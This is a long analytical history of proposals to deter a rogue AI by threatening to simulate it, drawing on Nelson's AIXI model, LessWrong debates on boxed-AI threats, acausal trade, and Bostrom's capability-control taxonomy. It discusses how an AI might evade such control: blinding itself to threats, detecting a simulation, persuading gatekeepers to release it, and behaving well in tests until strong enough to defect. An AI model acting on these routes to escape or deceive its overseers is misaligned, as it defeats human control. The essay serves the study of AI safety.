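The draft contains a condition for when AIXI will comply, but Nelson left himself a note to explain one of its terms later. The missing steps are short. Let *a* be the probability that AIXI assigns to "Alice won". A takeover is worth 1 if Bob won and nothing if Alice won, whereas compliance is worth 0.999 in either case. By the same reasoning as for the August promise, AIXI complies if

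*a* > 0.001.

AIXI gets *a* from the lengths of the two programs that explain its inputs. If L(Alice) and L(Bob) are their lengths in bits, then

log₂ P(Alice won) − log₂ P(Bob won) = L(Bob) − L(Alice).

When *a* is exactly 0.001, the odds against "Alice won" are 999 to 1. The base-2 logarithm of 1/999 is −9.96, which Nelson rounds to −10 bits. The program for "Alice won" can therefore be almost ten bits longer than the one for "Bob won" before AIXI stops complying. With nine extra bits, *a* is 1/513, or about 0.002, and AIXI complies. With ten, *a* is 1/1025, just below the 0.001 threshold, and AIXI takes over.

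The margin grows as Nelson asks less of the AI. If complying reduced AIXI's reward by a fraction *k*, the margin would be log₂((1 − *k*)/*k*) bits. This is about 20 bits for a reduction of one part in a million, but only about 3 bits for a reduction of a tenth.

Nelson thought the two programs would be very similar in length. They share the laws of nature and the history up to the coin toss, and the result of the toss takes up the same space whichever way the coin lands. Everything after that follows from the laws, including the friendly AI and its simulations, so even an enormous simulation adds nothing to the program's length. The main difference is in the instructions for locating AIXI's inputs and outputs. Nelson suggested that in Bob's world these might amount to "find the first powerful AGI to ever come into existence", and in Alice's world to the same phrase with "second" instead of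 "first".

This gives AIXI definite odds where Elga's principle gives none. Weatherson's doubts about definite probabilities don't affect AIXI either, because a formula determines its beliefs. But Nelson never counts the bits, and ten is a small margin. A program that locates a particular machine in a universe may be very long. Locating the channels of an AIXI in a friendly AI's laboratory could easily take a few dozen more bits than locating those of an AIXI that Bob has wired directly to the world. Program length also depends on the programming language, and changing the language could shift the difference by more than ten bits in either direction.

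AIXI cannot correct these initial weights by learning, because both programs fit its observations perfectly until it acts. Hutter describes a similar problem, in which an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with full reward in every later cycle, or to "hell", with none. The agent cannot know beforehand which action leads where, so no agent can do well in both versions of that world. Nelson's AIXI at least has a safe option, worth 0.999 whoever won the toss. Whether it takes that option depends only on the lengths of the two programs. The draft therefore establishes a condition under which AIXI would comply, but gives only an informal reason to think the condition holds.

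Peter de Blanc, the only reader to comment on the post, judged the model "technically sound as far as it goes". He pointed out that people could build more than one kind of unfriendly AI, but thought this did no harm as long as each kind thought it about equally likely that the friendly AI or humanity had created it. That condition is hard to meet outside the puzzle. Alice knows exactly which AI Bob would have built, but a real friendly AI would have to choose among a huge number of rogue AIs that people might have built, and the one that actually arose might doubt that a friendly AI would have chosen it. De Blanc also promised to think more about the problem and to take whatever action he would have wanted to precommit to before the first AI existed.

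### If AIXI copies itself

Nelson had already considered one way for the rogue AI to change the odds. In *AIXI Part 3, draft 0.1*, posted on 2 October 2007, he imagines that a law of physics limits AIXI to half the maximum reward but doesn't limit simulated copies. AIXI could build a "Happy AIXI" that relives its experience up to the halfway point and gets full reward from then on. Until that point, AIXI can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it expects more reward if such copies get built. Halfway through, however, the original would discover that it was the original and lose interest in the project. It would foresee this and never start, unless it could make copies that survived its later indifference, for example by sealing them in self-sufficient pods in outer space.

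In the coin puzzle, AIXI can fill the world with copies of itself if Bob won, but there is only one AIXI if Alice won. A program that may pick out any one of a vast number of AIXIs can be shorter than one that has to find a single machine, so copying makes "Bob won" more probable. If every copy counts equally and the odds were otherwise even, a thousand AIXIs in Bob's world would use up the ten-bit margin. Dr. Evil's brains in vats work the same way.

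Nelson later marked the draft as deprecated because he had come to think AIXI "doesn't really work like this". AIXI doesn't treat its own choices as evidence about which world it is in, so deciding to make copies would not change its estimate of who won the toss. An agent that did treat its choices as evidence might still use the trick, and he included that possibility in his list of failures that December.

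### Why the friendly AI has to be predictable

Nelson considered the transparency requirement essential. According to him, AIXItl assigns a permanent reward of 0 to any scenario it cannot compute. Suppose Alice's friendly AI were going to build a successor too powerful for AIXItl to predict. AIXItl would then expect a reward of 0 in Alice's world whether or not it complied, so only Bob's world would affect its decision. Taking over earns more reward in Bob's world, so AIXItl would do it no matter how likely it thought it was that Alice had won.

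The friendly AI therefore has to run within the limits *t* and *l*, and must never build anything that exceeds them. Nelson admitted that this "may be hard for Alice". A civilisation with a friendly superintelligence would have to stay simple enough for a rogue AI to predict.

The requirement comes from a detail of AIXItl's design. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, a reward of 0 would be the best possible result, and AIXItl would seek out scenarios it could not compute. Nelson concluded that transparency was not a general requirement for deterring unfriendly AIs. By the same reasoning, an AI's response to the promise may depend on an arbitrary choice that its makers never connected with simulations.

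### Two lists of failures

Seven weeks after the draft, Nelson published *Things that could go wrong*, which gives six reasons why an AI might prove "deterrence-proof". All six concern the AI's own reasoning, goals or behaviour. In December 2012 he posted *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, which has eleven entries. Seven of them concern the people and the friendly AI who are supposed to carry out the threat.

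#### An AI that rejects or ignores the possibility

Four of the six entries from 2007 describe an AI that never seriously considers that it might be in a simulation. It might destroy the world before it considered the question. Its logic might be faulty. Its makers, convinced that their own world is real, might program it to assume the same. Or it might have evolved, and found it useful to act as though it were not in a simulation.

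Nelson calls these AIs irrational in the sense that AIs in their position would do better on average if they accepted that they might be simulated. In the coin puzzle, with even odds, AIXIs that comply always get 0.999, while AIXIs that take over get only 0.5 on average. This criticism doesn't apply to two other kinds of AI, which Nelson listed together as the sixth entry. One has goals that refer only to things outside any simulation, so it has nothing to lose if it turns out to be a copy. The other has an explicit goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals.

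Nelson's October draft had suggested how an AI's inability to imagine being in a simulation might be useful. The inhabitants could put both candidate AIs in simulated environments and watch them. An unfriendly AI that believed its surroundings were real would "blow its cover" by attempting a takeover. The test would probably require a third AI to create the simulations, though Nelson thought such a specialised machine might be easier or safer to build than a friendly AI. He saw a kind of symmetry between the two methods, since an AI that dismisses the possibility of a simulation is vulnerable to the test, and one that takes it seriously may be open to deterrence. For an AI somewhere in between, both methods might work, or neither.

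By 2012 Nelson was much less confident that a capable AI would consider the possibility at all. His example was AIXItl, the agent he had used in his model. He wrote that it "cannot act constructively" in scenarios where it knows of computers at least as powerful as itself. Most futures that go well would contain such computers, so AIXItl has difficulty conceiving of many of the situations in which someone might simulate it. It has this difficulty because none of the programs it consults has time to simulate a second machine like AIXItl step by step. At best, a program could reason about that machine in outline.

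*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a corresponding problem for the unbounded AIXI. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it cannot consider one that contains another AIXI. The usual theoretical guarantees assume that the agent considers the true environment, so they don't apply in this case. Alice's promise can still work on AIXItl, but only if her civilisation permanently accepts the transparency requirement. Few civilisations would limit their computers that way for the sake of a threat against an AI that never existed.

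This weakness comes from AIXI's design, so other powerful agents may not share it. Wyeth and Hutter describe a version called reflective AIXI, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is no harder to compute than the environments it considers and so can reason about worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, which a real rogue AI would not have.

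Nelson's other example in 2012 was people's indifference to simulation arguments. He now accepted that the cause of this indifference might also affect many other powerful intelligences, perhaps all of them. He also added to his list AIs whose decision theory, or rule for choosing between actions, leads them to ignore this kind of deterrence as "coercion". Users of the forum LessWrong had raised a similar objection in 2010.

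#### Other simulators

Commenting on the first list, Vassar raised a problem that Nelson had left out. An AI might recognise that it was more likely to be in another type of simulation, where friendly behaviour was not the best policy. It might also find a small chance of an infinite payoff, either in the real world or in some unlikely kind of simulation, and act on that chance alone because no finite threat could outweigh it.

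The AIXI model avoids both problems by assumption. Rewards of 0 or 1 over a limited number of cycles cannot add up to infinity, and Nelson assumes a world that AIXI can deduce, in which only "Alice won" and "Bob won" survive as explanations. A real AI would have no such guarantee. If a third explanation involving a different simulator were ten bits shorter than "Alice won", it would get about a thousand times the weight, and that simulator's wishes would influence the AI far more than Alice's. Nelson gave this problem its own entry in the 2012 list, warning that other simulation arguments might "completely overwhelm" his own and make the AI's behaviour hard to predict or influence.

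#### A reward smaller than the cost

AIXI is unusually easy to satisfy, because a friendly AI can satisfy it completely by sending it a 1 in every cycle. Vassar suggested that a different AI might measure success as a fraction of the largest possible payoff, so a small share of the available resources would be worth little to it. Nelson replied that he wasn't sure what "possible payoff" meant here. Five years later he listed a version of the problem himself, giving the example of an AI whose utility is proportional to the percentage of the cosmos's resources it directly controls.

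Suppose the friendly side offers a compliant copy one part in 100,000 of its resources, the limit Nelson had set in the Open Promise. If the AI thinks it equally likely that it is the copy or the original, it will give up at most one part in 100,000 of its own resources in return. That is more than enough to spare the Earth, which is a far smaller part of the cosmos. But if sparing people also raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in 50,000, that risk alone would outweigh the reward. Nelson concluded that if even a tiny change in behaviour means a significant minimum loss for the AI, "we will be unable to cooperate at all".

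#### A simulation that costs too much, or that nobody runs

The coin gives Alice an even chance by assumption. Nelson noted in 2012 that, in reality, a human-made singularity might have no significant chance of turning out friendly, in which case a rogue AI would have no simulators to fear. Even a friendly civilisation might decide against a simulation because a useful one would take too many resources, carry a serious risk of the rogue AI escaping, or break the civilisation's ethical rules against creating such a mind. The 2007 list included none of these obstacles, though gwern0 had raised the point about computing power in the comments. A rogue AI that foresaw any of these obstacles would think it less likely that it was a copy.

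Nelson also thought that people might not bother, even if the simulation took few resources. This is close to the credibility gap. His last entry describes the opposite case, in which the friendly AI might follow a decision theory that led it to spend limited resources on deterrence, even against people's wishes at the time. He had touched on this in October 2007, when he wondered whether Alice could skip the detailed instructions and give her AI the goal of maximising its own prior probability of existing. If friendly AIs would spend resources on deterrence unprompted, a rogue AI able to predict them would have reason to hold back even if nobody had made Nelson's promise.

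## 2010: LessWrong tests the threat and recasts it as a trade

In 2010 the argument over Nelson's proposal moved to LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking, decision theory and AI. One of that year's earliest discussions considered the reverse case, in which a human was the target of the threat.

### A boxed AI makes the threat

Stuart Armstrong's post *The AI in a box boxes you*, which was on the forum by early February, imagines a superintelligent AI that can only calculate and talk to its keeper. The AI tells him that it is running a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. If he answers that he doesn't care about copies, the AI adds that it set this up five minutes ago and that every copy is having the same conversation. By Elga's principle, the keeper should think he has a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the real one.

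A LessWrong user recognised this as a twist on Nelson's idea. Another wondered whether the two cases were symmetrical. Nelson's promisers commit unconditionally to simulating rogue AIs, in a history where they already have the means. The boxed AI may have to escape before it can carry out its threat. If the keeper refuses, the AI stays in the box, and if he gives in, it no longer needs to simulate anybody.

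A third user asked how the keeper could be sure that nobody else would release the AI. The answer was that the threat is credible only in proportion to the AI's chance of getting out without the keeper's help. But even a small chance can be enough. If it is 1 per cent and the AI would run a million copies after escaping, the expected number of copies is still 10,000, and a keeper who counts every copy equally should still think he is almost certainly one of them. An AI with enough computing power to run the copies inside the box, as Armstrong's has, doesn't need to escape to carry out the threat. The keeper's best protection is to be someone who would refuse anyway, since the AI then gains nothing by threatening him. A rogue AI could protect itself from Nelson's promise in the same way.

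### An AI that makes itself deaf to threats

In May, a user posted an objection of this kind in one of the forum's open threads and invited discussion. The user wrote that AI deterrence fails for "Schellingian" reasons. Thomas Schelling was an economist who studied threats and bargaining. Since at least that February, LessWrong users had been commenting on *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post about his best-known book. Schelling taught that weakness can be an advantage. Somebody who cannot receive a threat cannot give in to it, so it may help to cut the telephone line before the threat arrives.

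A rogue AI could escape such threats by rewriting itself, before it first looked at the outside world, so that it could no longer understand them. If a friendly AI later simulated it, the copy would rewrite itself at the same early point. The copy would never understand the promise of punishment, so no punishment could change its behaviour. Nelson had relied on people moving first, because they could publish their promise before the AI existed. But the simulated AI would commit itself before the simulators could threaten it.

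A commenter in the same thread replied that deterrence would be bound to fail only if all AIs modified themselves to ignore threats from every agent, including agents they considered irrational, and every deterrence simulation counted as a threat. The commenter saw no reason to believe either condition would hold and asked for a concrete definition of "threat".

Both conditions matter. Ignoring threats usually works because a sensible opponent stops making threats that achieve nothing, but it doesn't protect against someone who carries them out regardless. An AI that wanted to shut out threats might still want to hear offers. Nelson's promise contains both a punishment and a reward, so an AI that made itself unable to understand the promise would also lose the reward.

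The objection came up again later that year, in a thread about Nelson's 2007 message. Its author still thought it sounded neat but had no idea whether it was correct. One reply was that the objection fails if the simulators intend to carry out their policy whether or not they expect the AI to blind itself. An AI that realised this might decide not to blind itself. Nelson's simulators gain nothing in 2050 by punishing any copy, so if they would keep their promise at all, a blinded copy gives them no new reason to break it.

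Another participant worked out when self-modification would pay. Let Pb be the AI's chance of completing its calculation if it converts the Earth into computronium, Pg its chance if it leaves the Earth alone, and Pn the probability it assigns to not being in a simulation. An AI that has blinded itself always takes over, so it completes the calculation with probability Pb × Pn, compared with Pg for an AI that stays open to the promise and complies. Self-modification pays only if

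Pb × Pn > Pg.

Suppose that the AI has a 99 per cent chance of completing the calculation if it takes over and a 95 per cent chance if it complies. Blinding itself then improves its chances only if Pn is above 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is simulated, it does slightly better by complying, because blinding itself would give it only a 94 per cent chance of success. If it thinks the chance is only 2 per cent, blinding itself raises its chance of success to 97 per cent.

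Apart from the variable names, this is the same condition that makes an ordinary takeover worthwhile. An AI that makes itself ignore the promise has the same prospects as one that reads the promise and defies it. Making itself ignore the promise would help only if the simulators gave up on AIs that had done so.

The participant added that Pn comes from the AI's prior beliefs, since nothing the AI observes could change it, whether in a perfect simulation or in the real world. The participant concluded that people shouldn't build an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument. The AI also has to blind itself before it looks at the world, when it hasn't read the promise and doesn't know whether anyone made one. It may therefore be giving up a reward to escape a threat that doesn't exist.

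This leaves a stand-off that the arithmetic cannot settle. A rogue AI would like to be the kind that blinds itself whatever the simulators do, because they might then not bother with it, while the simulators would like to be the kind that punish it whatever it does. They live in different histories, so neither moves first in any ordinary sense. If both hold firm, the real AI destroys mankind and its copies never finish their calculation.

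### Which rogue AIs to simulate

A critic in the later thread objected that nobody could promise to simulate every rogue AI that people might build, because there are so many things such an AI might want to calculate. De Blanc had also mentioned the number of possible rogue AIs as a difficulty in 2007.

The reply was that the friendly AI could draw rogue AIs at random from an estimated distribution of those that people might have created. It would only need to draw enough of them that any AI open to deterrence would take seriously the possibility that it was in a simulation.

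The critic thought this would spread the sample too thin, even if every rogue AI wanted to perform a finite calculation. One might look for large Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two), another might want the digits of pi, and a third those of Euler's constant. The critic, a graduate student, could think of at least three more constants that mattered mainly to their own research. With so many mathematicians in the world, each with a similar list, any rogue AI should think it unlikely that somebody was simulating it.

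But a rogue AI with an obscure goal was also unlikely to arise. Suppose there are a million equally likely kinds of rogue AI, the friendly scenario has a one in ten chance, and the friendly AI would simulate 1,000 of those kinds, chosen at random. The chance that a real AI of one particular kind takes over is then 0.9 in a million. The expected number of simulated AIs of that kind is 0.1 × 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 100 in a million. An AI of that kind that counts every copy equally should therefore be about 99 per cent confident that it is simulated. The number of kinds cancels out, so the answer would be the same with a billion.

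The critic's objection has force if the sample doesn't follow the true odds. If the friendly AI draws some kind of rogue AI a hundred times less often than it should, an AI of that kind has a hundred times less reason to worry. The two histories are the same until they diverge, which would help a friendly AI avoid such mistakes. It could find out which constants the mathematicians of the time cared about, including the critic's three.

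Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quotes a later version of the objection from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who expected surviving humans to have trouble working out exactly what had killed their counterparts elsewhere. Matolcsi replies that the objection doesn't apply to a proposal based on simulations, because his simulators never have to guess what a rogue AI wanted. They simulate whole societies on the verge of building one and see what emerges. If the societies are realistic, this should produce the different kinds of rogue AI in roughly the right proportions.

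### Whether the AI could tell

The same critic doubted that anyone could accurately simulate reality without enormous resources. Someone asked in reply how sure the critic could be of not already living in an approximate simulation. The real world might be far more detailed, and the inhabitants of a simpler, simulated world would expect only the precision they had always seen.

The critic answered that a self-improving AI would be much better than a person at noticing small discrepancies. It could also work out whether the physics of its universe made detailed simulations practical. If not, it should think it unlikely that it was in one. The defender replied that the AI would have no reliable experience of reality to compare its world with. A simulation could even combine simplified physics with a general rule that edited the memory of any agent that realised where it was. The critic thought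 this possible but unlikely, since it would require very detailed rules about agents instead of a plain simulation of physics. It was also unclear how such a rule would work on an AI that rebuilt its own memory.

The defender's argument works better for Bostrom's unknown simulators than for Nelson's. Bostrom's simulators may live in a universe far richer than anything the people they simulate can imagine, so those people can't tell from their own world's level of detail whether it is simulated. Nelson's simulators live under the same physics as the original rogue AI, so if the original observed any detail that they lacked the resources to simulate, it could conclude that it was real.

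Memory editing would close this gap if it worked. The simulators could give every copy that tested its world a false memory of finding all the detail it had looked for. A real AI that knew this could no longer trust its memory that its world had passed the test. But the real AI would have to believe that the simulators could edit a mind like its own without leaving a trace, and it would understand that mind much better than the people who made the promise.

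### Whether a simulated loss counts

Nelson's 2007 list of failures had included AIs whose goals refer only to things outside any simulation. The critic gave the example of an AI whose goal was to make paperclips, where simulated paperclips didn't count. The defender conceded the point and added that the AI would need a goal it could satisfy completely, such as a finite calculation.

Another participant rejected this kind of threat altogether and said they would choose torture in a simulation over complying. The threat is empty if the person threatened is in the real world. A simulated copy can reason that anyone desperate enough to try this must be losing in the world outside. The copy would then put up with some pain for the sake of the original, whose position is the one that matters because whoever controls the outer world can change the inner one at will. Nelson, in *Adam Elga on deterrence*,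 had guessed that Elga himself would give this answer.

A third commenter tested this attitude with numbers. In the example, an agent thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation created purely to force the real agent to comply. If the agent is real, it loses 10 units of utility by complying and gains 50 by defying the threat. If it is simulated, it gains 10 by complying and loses 100 by defying. The commenter took the objection to mean that the agent should multiply simulated outcomes by a small factor, such as 0.001.

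| Choice | If real | If simulated | Expected utility, no discount | Expected utility, simulated outcomes × 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −10 | +10 | 0 | −4.995 |
| Defy | +50 | −100 | −25 | +24.95 |

The discount reverses the decision. With these payoffs, the agent complies only if it values simulated outcomes at more than about 55 per cent of real ones. But the simulators can still make an agent with a smaller discount factor comply by running more copies. At a factor of 0.001, it would comply once the odds that it was simulated exceeded about 545 to 1. Only an agent that gave simulated outcomes no weight would refuse however many copies they ran.

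The person who preferred torture hadn't meant quite this, but liked it. They had meant to distinguish benefits that consist purely in experience, which are as good in a perfect simulation as anywhere else, from accomplishments, which are worth less if somebody outside can undo them at any moment. On this view, the right discount depends on what the agent wants.

That is why the objection fails against the AI in Nelson's message. As another user replied, that AI wants only to see C computed, which can happen inside a simulation too. The objector accepted this for what they called a contrived example, but doubted that a coherent AI would view its goal that way. They argued that computing C must ultimately mean something physical, such as storing the result in a particular medium, and that an AI that cared about the medium might not accept a simulated one.

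### From threat to trade

The same objector then described a deal that might work better. People who had won in another history could perform the rogue AI's calculation, and in return the AI would spare people in its own history and accept a slightly worse result. The AI would only have to find the offer credible and care about what happened in a history that had branched off from its own long before. It wouldn't have to be unsure whether it was real.

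Another participant said that Nelson's original version did not quite make sense, but that a contributor called "norman noman" and others had reworked it into one that did. In their version, nobody has a first-mover advantage and deterrence is no longer one-way. The rogue AI and the friendly AI cooperate, presumably along with many other AIs of both kinds, all simulating each other. The participant was unsure whether the world really works like that.

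This kind of arrangement is now usually called acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of the other. A friendly AI in one history works out which rogue AIs might have arisen instead and what they would do. It devotes some of its resources to the goals of those that would spare people in their own histories. A rogue AI in another history works out that a friendly AI would do this, and spares people because that support depends on it. If either AI predicts that the other wouldn't do its part, it keeps its resources.

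Recasting the threat as a trade answers several of the earlier objections. Nobody has to make a public promise in 2007, though such a promise might still help the rogue AI predict what a friendly AI would do. The payment can be real matter and energy, so it can tempt an AI that sees no value in simulated paperclips. An AI that had made itself ignore threats would also have no reason to refuse a payment it wanted, provided it could still recognise one.

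Trade also has its own problems. In a separate LessWrong exchange, a game theorist proposed a similar scheme before someone else mentioned Nelson's. A powerful AI would come to believe that a more powerful one might be simulating it and would switch it off unless it irrevocably made itself friendly. It would also have to commit to simulating another AI, unless it later learned that it was in a simulation itself. The game theorist called this a crazy idea, fit only for a last-ditch effort, and doubted that there was a way around the "multiple equilibria" problem. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that suits each party as long as the others stick to it. If all the AIs expected each other to demand friendliness to humans, the scheme might sustain itself, but it might do so equally well if they all expected each other to demand paperclips.

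### Nesov and counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov had set out the trade in June 2010, using a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you, say, $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

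Paying now gains you nothing, because the coin won't be tossed again. But people disposed to pay do better on average. Before the toss, they can expect half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, while people who would refuse can expect nothing. Someone who chooses the policy that looks best before the toss will therefore pay, even after seeing tails.

In Nesov's analogy, the coin decides whether people build a friendly or an unfriendly AI. The unfriendly AI sees that the coin has landed in its favor and gives up a small part of its world to the friendly AI's goals, which corresponds to paying the $100. The friendly AI plays Omega's role, since it would have given up some of its own world to the unfriendly AI's goals if the coin had landed the other way.

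An AI that reasons like this may cooperate even if it is certain that it is real, so the argument no longer depends on indexical uncertainty, but it does require the AI to have a particular decision theory. An AI that considers only what its action can still cause will keep the $100, and the only way to influence it is to make it doubt that it is real. Matolcsi treats the trade and the simulation proposal as basically the same plan, and finds the simulation version easier to think about. The AI would make the same concession in both, but it could accept one argument and reject the other.

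### The price of a concession

One participant in the later thread commented that such a small probability of being simulated couldn't buy much in reality, though it could buy something. How much it buys depends on what the AI receives in return. Let *p* again be the probability that the AI is a copy. Let *d* be the share of resources that it gives up by complying in the rogue world, and *r* the share that a compliant copy receives in the friendly one. If the two worlds are equally large and the AI's utility is proportional to the resources it gets, compliance pays when

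*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *d*.

If the AI sees an even chance that it is a copy, the friendly side has to offer slightly more than it asks for. At a one in ten chance, the offer has to be more than nine times the request, and at one in a hundred, more than 99 times. Matolcsi would ask the AI to leave humanity the Earth and would give it ten planets in return. An AI that cared only about the number of planets it could use should accept if it put the chance that it was a copy above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

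The friendly side would have to reward every compliant copy, so running more copies would not reduce the total it gives up, even though this raises *p*. The table uses the formula for *p* from Nelson's original promise, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of the friendly scenario and a concession of one planet.

| Number of copies | Probability of being a copy (*p*) | Minimum payment per copy, in planets | Minimum total payment, in planets |
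|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 99 | 0.500 | 1 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.099 | 99 |

The total is always 99 planets. If *q* is the chance of the friendly scenario, the friendly side has to give more than *d* × (1 − *q*)/*q* in total, however it divides that amount. An AI that only wants to finish a calculation is much easier to trade with, because the friendly side can give each extra copy everything it wants by running the calculation once more.

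Nesov's reasoning leads to the same total without the formula for *p*. An AI that chooses its policy as if before the coin toss expects to lose *d* with probability 1 − *q* and to gain its share of the total payment with probability *q*. It doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to be a copy, so the dispute over whether every copy counts equally doesn't affect the result. The number of possible rogue AIs doesn't affect it either, provided the friendly side chooses whom to pay in proportion to how likely each was to arise.

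The formula also implies that, averaged over both scenarios, people give up at least as many resources as they receive. The trade makes sense for them only because their first planet is worth far more to them than their hundredth, especially if everyone they know lives on it. Matolcsi acknowledges that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being and would rather fill the extra planets with happy people.

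One objector in the 2010 thread feared that a civilisation that had survived might spend everything it had on simulating all the disasters that could have happened instead. By the formula above, this is too pessimistic if people ask for only a modest concession. Even if the friendly scenario had only a one in a million chance, the friendly civilisation could secure the Earth by offering about a million planets, a small fraction of a galaxy with more than a hundred billion stars. But the offer must grow in proportion to what people ask for, so at the same odds, securing one millionth of the rogue AI's resources would take practically everything the friendly civilisation owned.

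Another participant worried that if unfriendly AIs were much more likely than friendly ones, they could outbid any friendly AI and penalize people for opposing them. The participant couldn't see why people shouldn't then help build an unfriendly AI, and was puzzled that the forum didn't discuss the subject more often.

### Unfriendly AI or no AI at all

Nesov had drawn a different conclusion, which he called surprising. He compared three outcomes: a friendly AI, an unfriendly AI, and "Doom", a disaster that ends civilisation and leaves no rational agent in charge of the world. A friendly AI was by far the best. But he argued that an unfriendly AI was much better than Doom, because it could trade with the friendly AI that might have existed in its place, while Doom would leave nobody to trade and nothing to offer. He therefore thought people should exchange some risk of Doom for an equal risk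 of unfriendly AI if they could do so while giving up only a negligible part of their chance of a friendly AI.

Invented figures can illustrate what "negligible" means here. Suppose the concessions people could get from an unfriendly AI, minus what they would give up in return if the AI were friendly, are worth a thousandth of the difference between a friendly future and Doom. Replacing a 10 per cent risk of Doom with a 10 per cent risk of unfriendly AI is then worth as much as a 0.01 per cent chance of a friendly future. People would be worse off if this change lowered the chance of a friendly AI by more than 0.01 percentage points, or if the trade failed and the unfriendly AI did harm that would not happen if the planet were dead.

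Another user suggested that the victims of that harm could be aliens, since an unfriendly AI would spread into space and might reach some who would otherwise have built a partly friendly AI of their own. The same user thought this concern could mostly be set aside, because aliens who might have succeeded would also have something to trade with. In another exchange, a user suggested that an AI might spare people and treat them well simply because benevolent aliens elsewhere could be modelling it and might reward it for doing so. The other participant admitted to having forgotten about such trades but, without a formal model, was still unsure how well they worked.

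Another user later asked Nesov whether he still agreed with his June comment. Nesov said his best guess was the same, but he had become significantly less certain. He said other analogies gave different answers, and his own argument wasn't much more rigorous than they were. He also couldn't see how anyone could use such considerations. The user suggested that somebody who knew how to build an unfriendly AI could work out the theory in advance, estimate how long the programming would take, and be ready to start if some other catastrophe became certain. The user conceded that this could easily go wrong.

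## 2012 to 2014: Anthropic capture joins the list of capability-control methods

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) named anthropic capture and listed it among methods for controlling AI. Two surveys written before the book cover many of the same methods, but neither includes the threat of a simulation, under any name, among its ways of confining or checking an AI.

### The surveys before the book

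*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. An Oracle AI is a confined system that can only answer questions. The paper sorts the methods for keeping one safe into three loose groups. Capability control restricts what the AI can do, learn or transmit. Motivational control gives it aims that don't harm people. Checks and balances catch it when it starts to misbehave. Bostrom's later scheme uses almost the same names for the first two groups.

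One of the paper's capability-control methods looks a lot like anthropic capture. The operators could add "fake levels of reality" by running the AI on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, inside other virtual machines. But these levels serve only as extra barriers to escape. The paper rates them as useful for a highly technical AI that answers highly technical questions, and doesn't suggest that an AI might behave better because it suspected there was another level. The two ideas are close, since an AI that had already broken out of three fake levels would have good reason to expect a fourth.

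The paper also comes close to anthropic capture when it discusses "honey-pots", tempting but forbidden resources that the operators leave out to see whether the AI will touch them. It dismisses them as nearly useless against a superintelligence, because Adam and Eve would never have gone near the apple if they had been smarter than God. Anthropic capture takes advantage of the same caution, since an AI that can't tell whether its entire world is a honey-pot has to avoid misbehaving anywhere.

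In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed many more proposals and divided them into measures for society, external constraints on an AI and internal constraints in its design. The journal received their survey in April 2014 and published it online that December. In a footnote, they say they wrote it before Bostrom's book came out and had no time to take the book properly into account.

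Simulations appear among the external constraints, again as a form of confinement. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed isolated virtual worlds in which people could watch an AI before deciding whether to release it, but he objected that watching the AI already lets some information out. Sotala and Yampolskiy also report that Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had considered nesting such worlds inside each other and had not found the idea very promising. So Bostrom had already written about using layers of simulation to confine an AI.

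The methods most similar to anthropic capture appear among the internal constraints, under "motivational weaknesses", which make an AI easier to control without making its values any safer. Shulman proposed giving an AI an easily satisfied goal, so that it gets nearly its maximum reward just for continuing to receive a signal that people can cut off. It would then rather cooperate than attack, even if it was very sure of winning. In the "simpleton gambit" of Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, people promise an AI everything it could ever want if it turns itself into a harmless simpleton. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a third bargain, for an AI that cares only about its own survival. It would accept confinement in return for people's promise not to threaten it, provided it believed that they could protect it better than it could protect itself.

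Like anthropic capture, all three bargains reward an AI for cooperating, but the reward comes from people in the AI's own world rather than from a simulator. Sotala and Yampolskiy don't list Nelson's proposal beside any of these related ideas, although it had been online for more than six years when the journal received their survey, and LessWrong users had argued about it at length.

They report a consensus that external constraints might buy time with a less advanced AI but would be useless against a superintelligent one. Anthropic capture, if it works at all, is an exception, because the AI's superior abilities don't help it against someone outside its world.

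### Bostrom's taxonomy

In chapter 9 of the book, Bostrom treats the control of AI as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests. The sponsor of an AI project has this problem with its human developers, and can use familiar remedies such as background checks and independent audits. The project then has the same problem with the superintelligence it builds, and Bostrom calls this the control problem. Testing isn't enough to solve it, because an AI that can plan may behave well in trials only until it is strong enough to misbehave. People have to put their chosen control method in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

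He divides the methods into two classes. Motivation selection shapes the AI's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and comes in four kinds: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

Boxing confines the AI physically and restricts the information that leaves the box. Bostrom illustrates how easily people could overlook a gap. A computer with no arms and no network connection can still send radio signals by moving electrons around its circuits in certain patterns. In 1975, a hobbyist used this effect to make an Altair 8800, an early home computer, play music through a nearby transistor radio. A metal mesh around the box would block the signals, but the AI might still persuade the people who talk to it to let it out. In an informal experiment, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded three of five gatekeepers to release him, using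 only typed messages.

Stunting limits the AI's intellect or its access to information. An AI that is stunted too little is still intelligent enough to improve itself, while one that is stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software". Withholding information may not help much, since a superintelligence given only data on peptide chemistry could infer a good deal about the instruments, brains and societies that produced the data.

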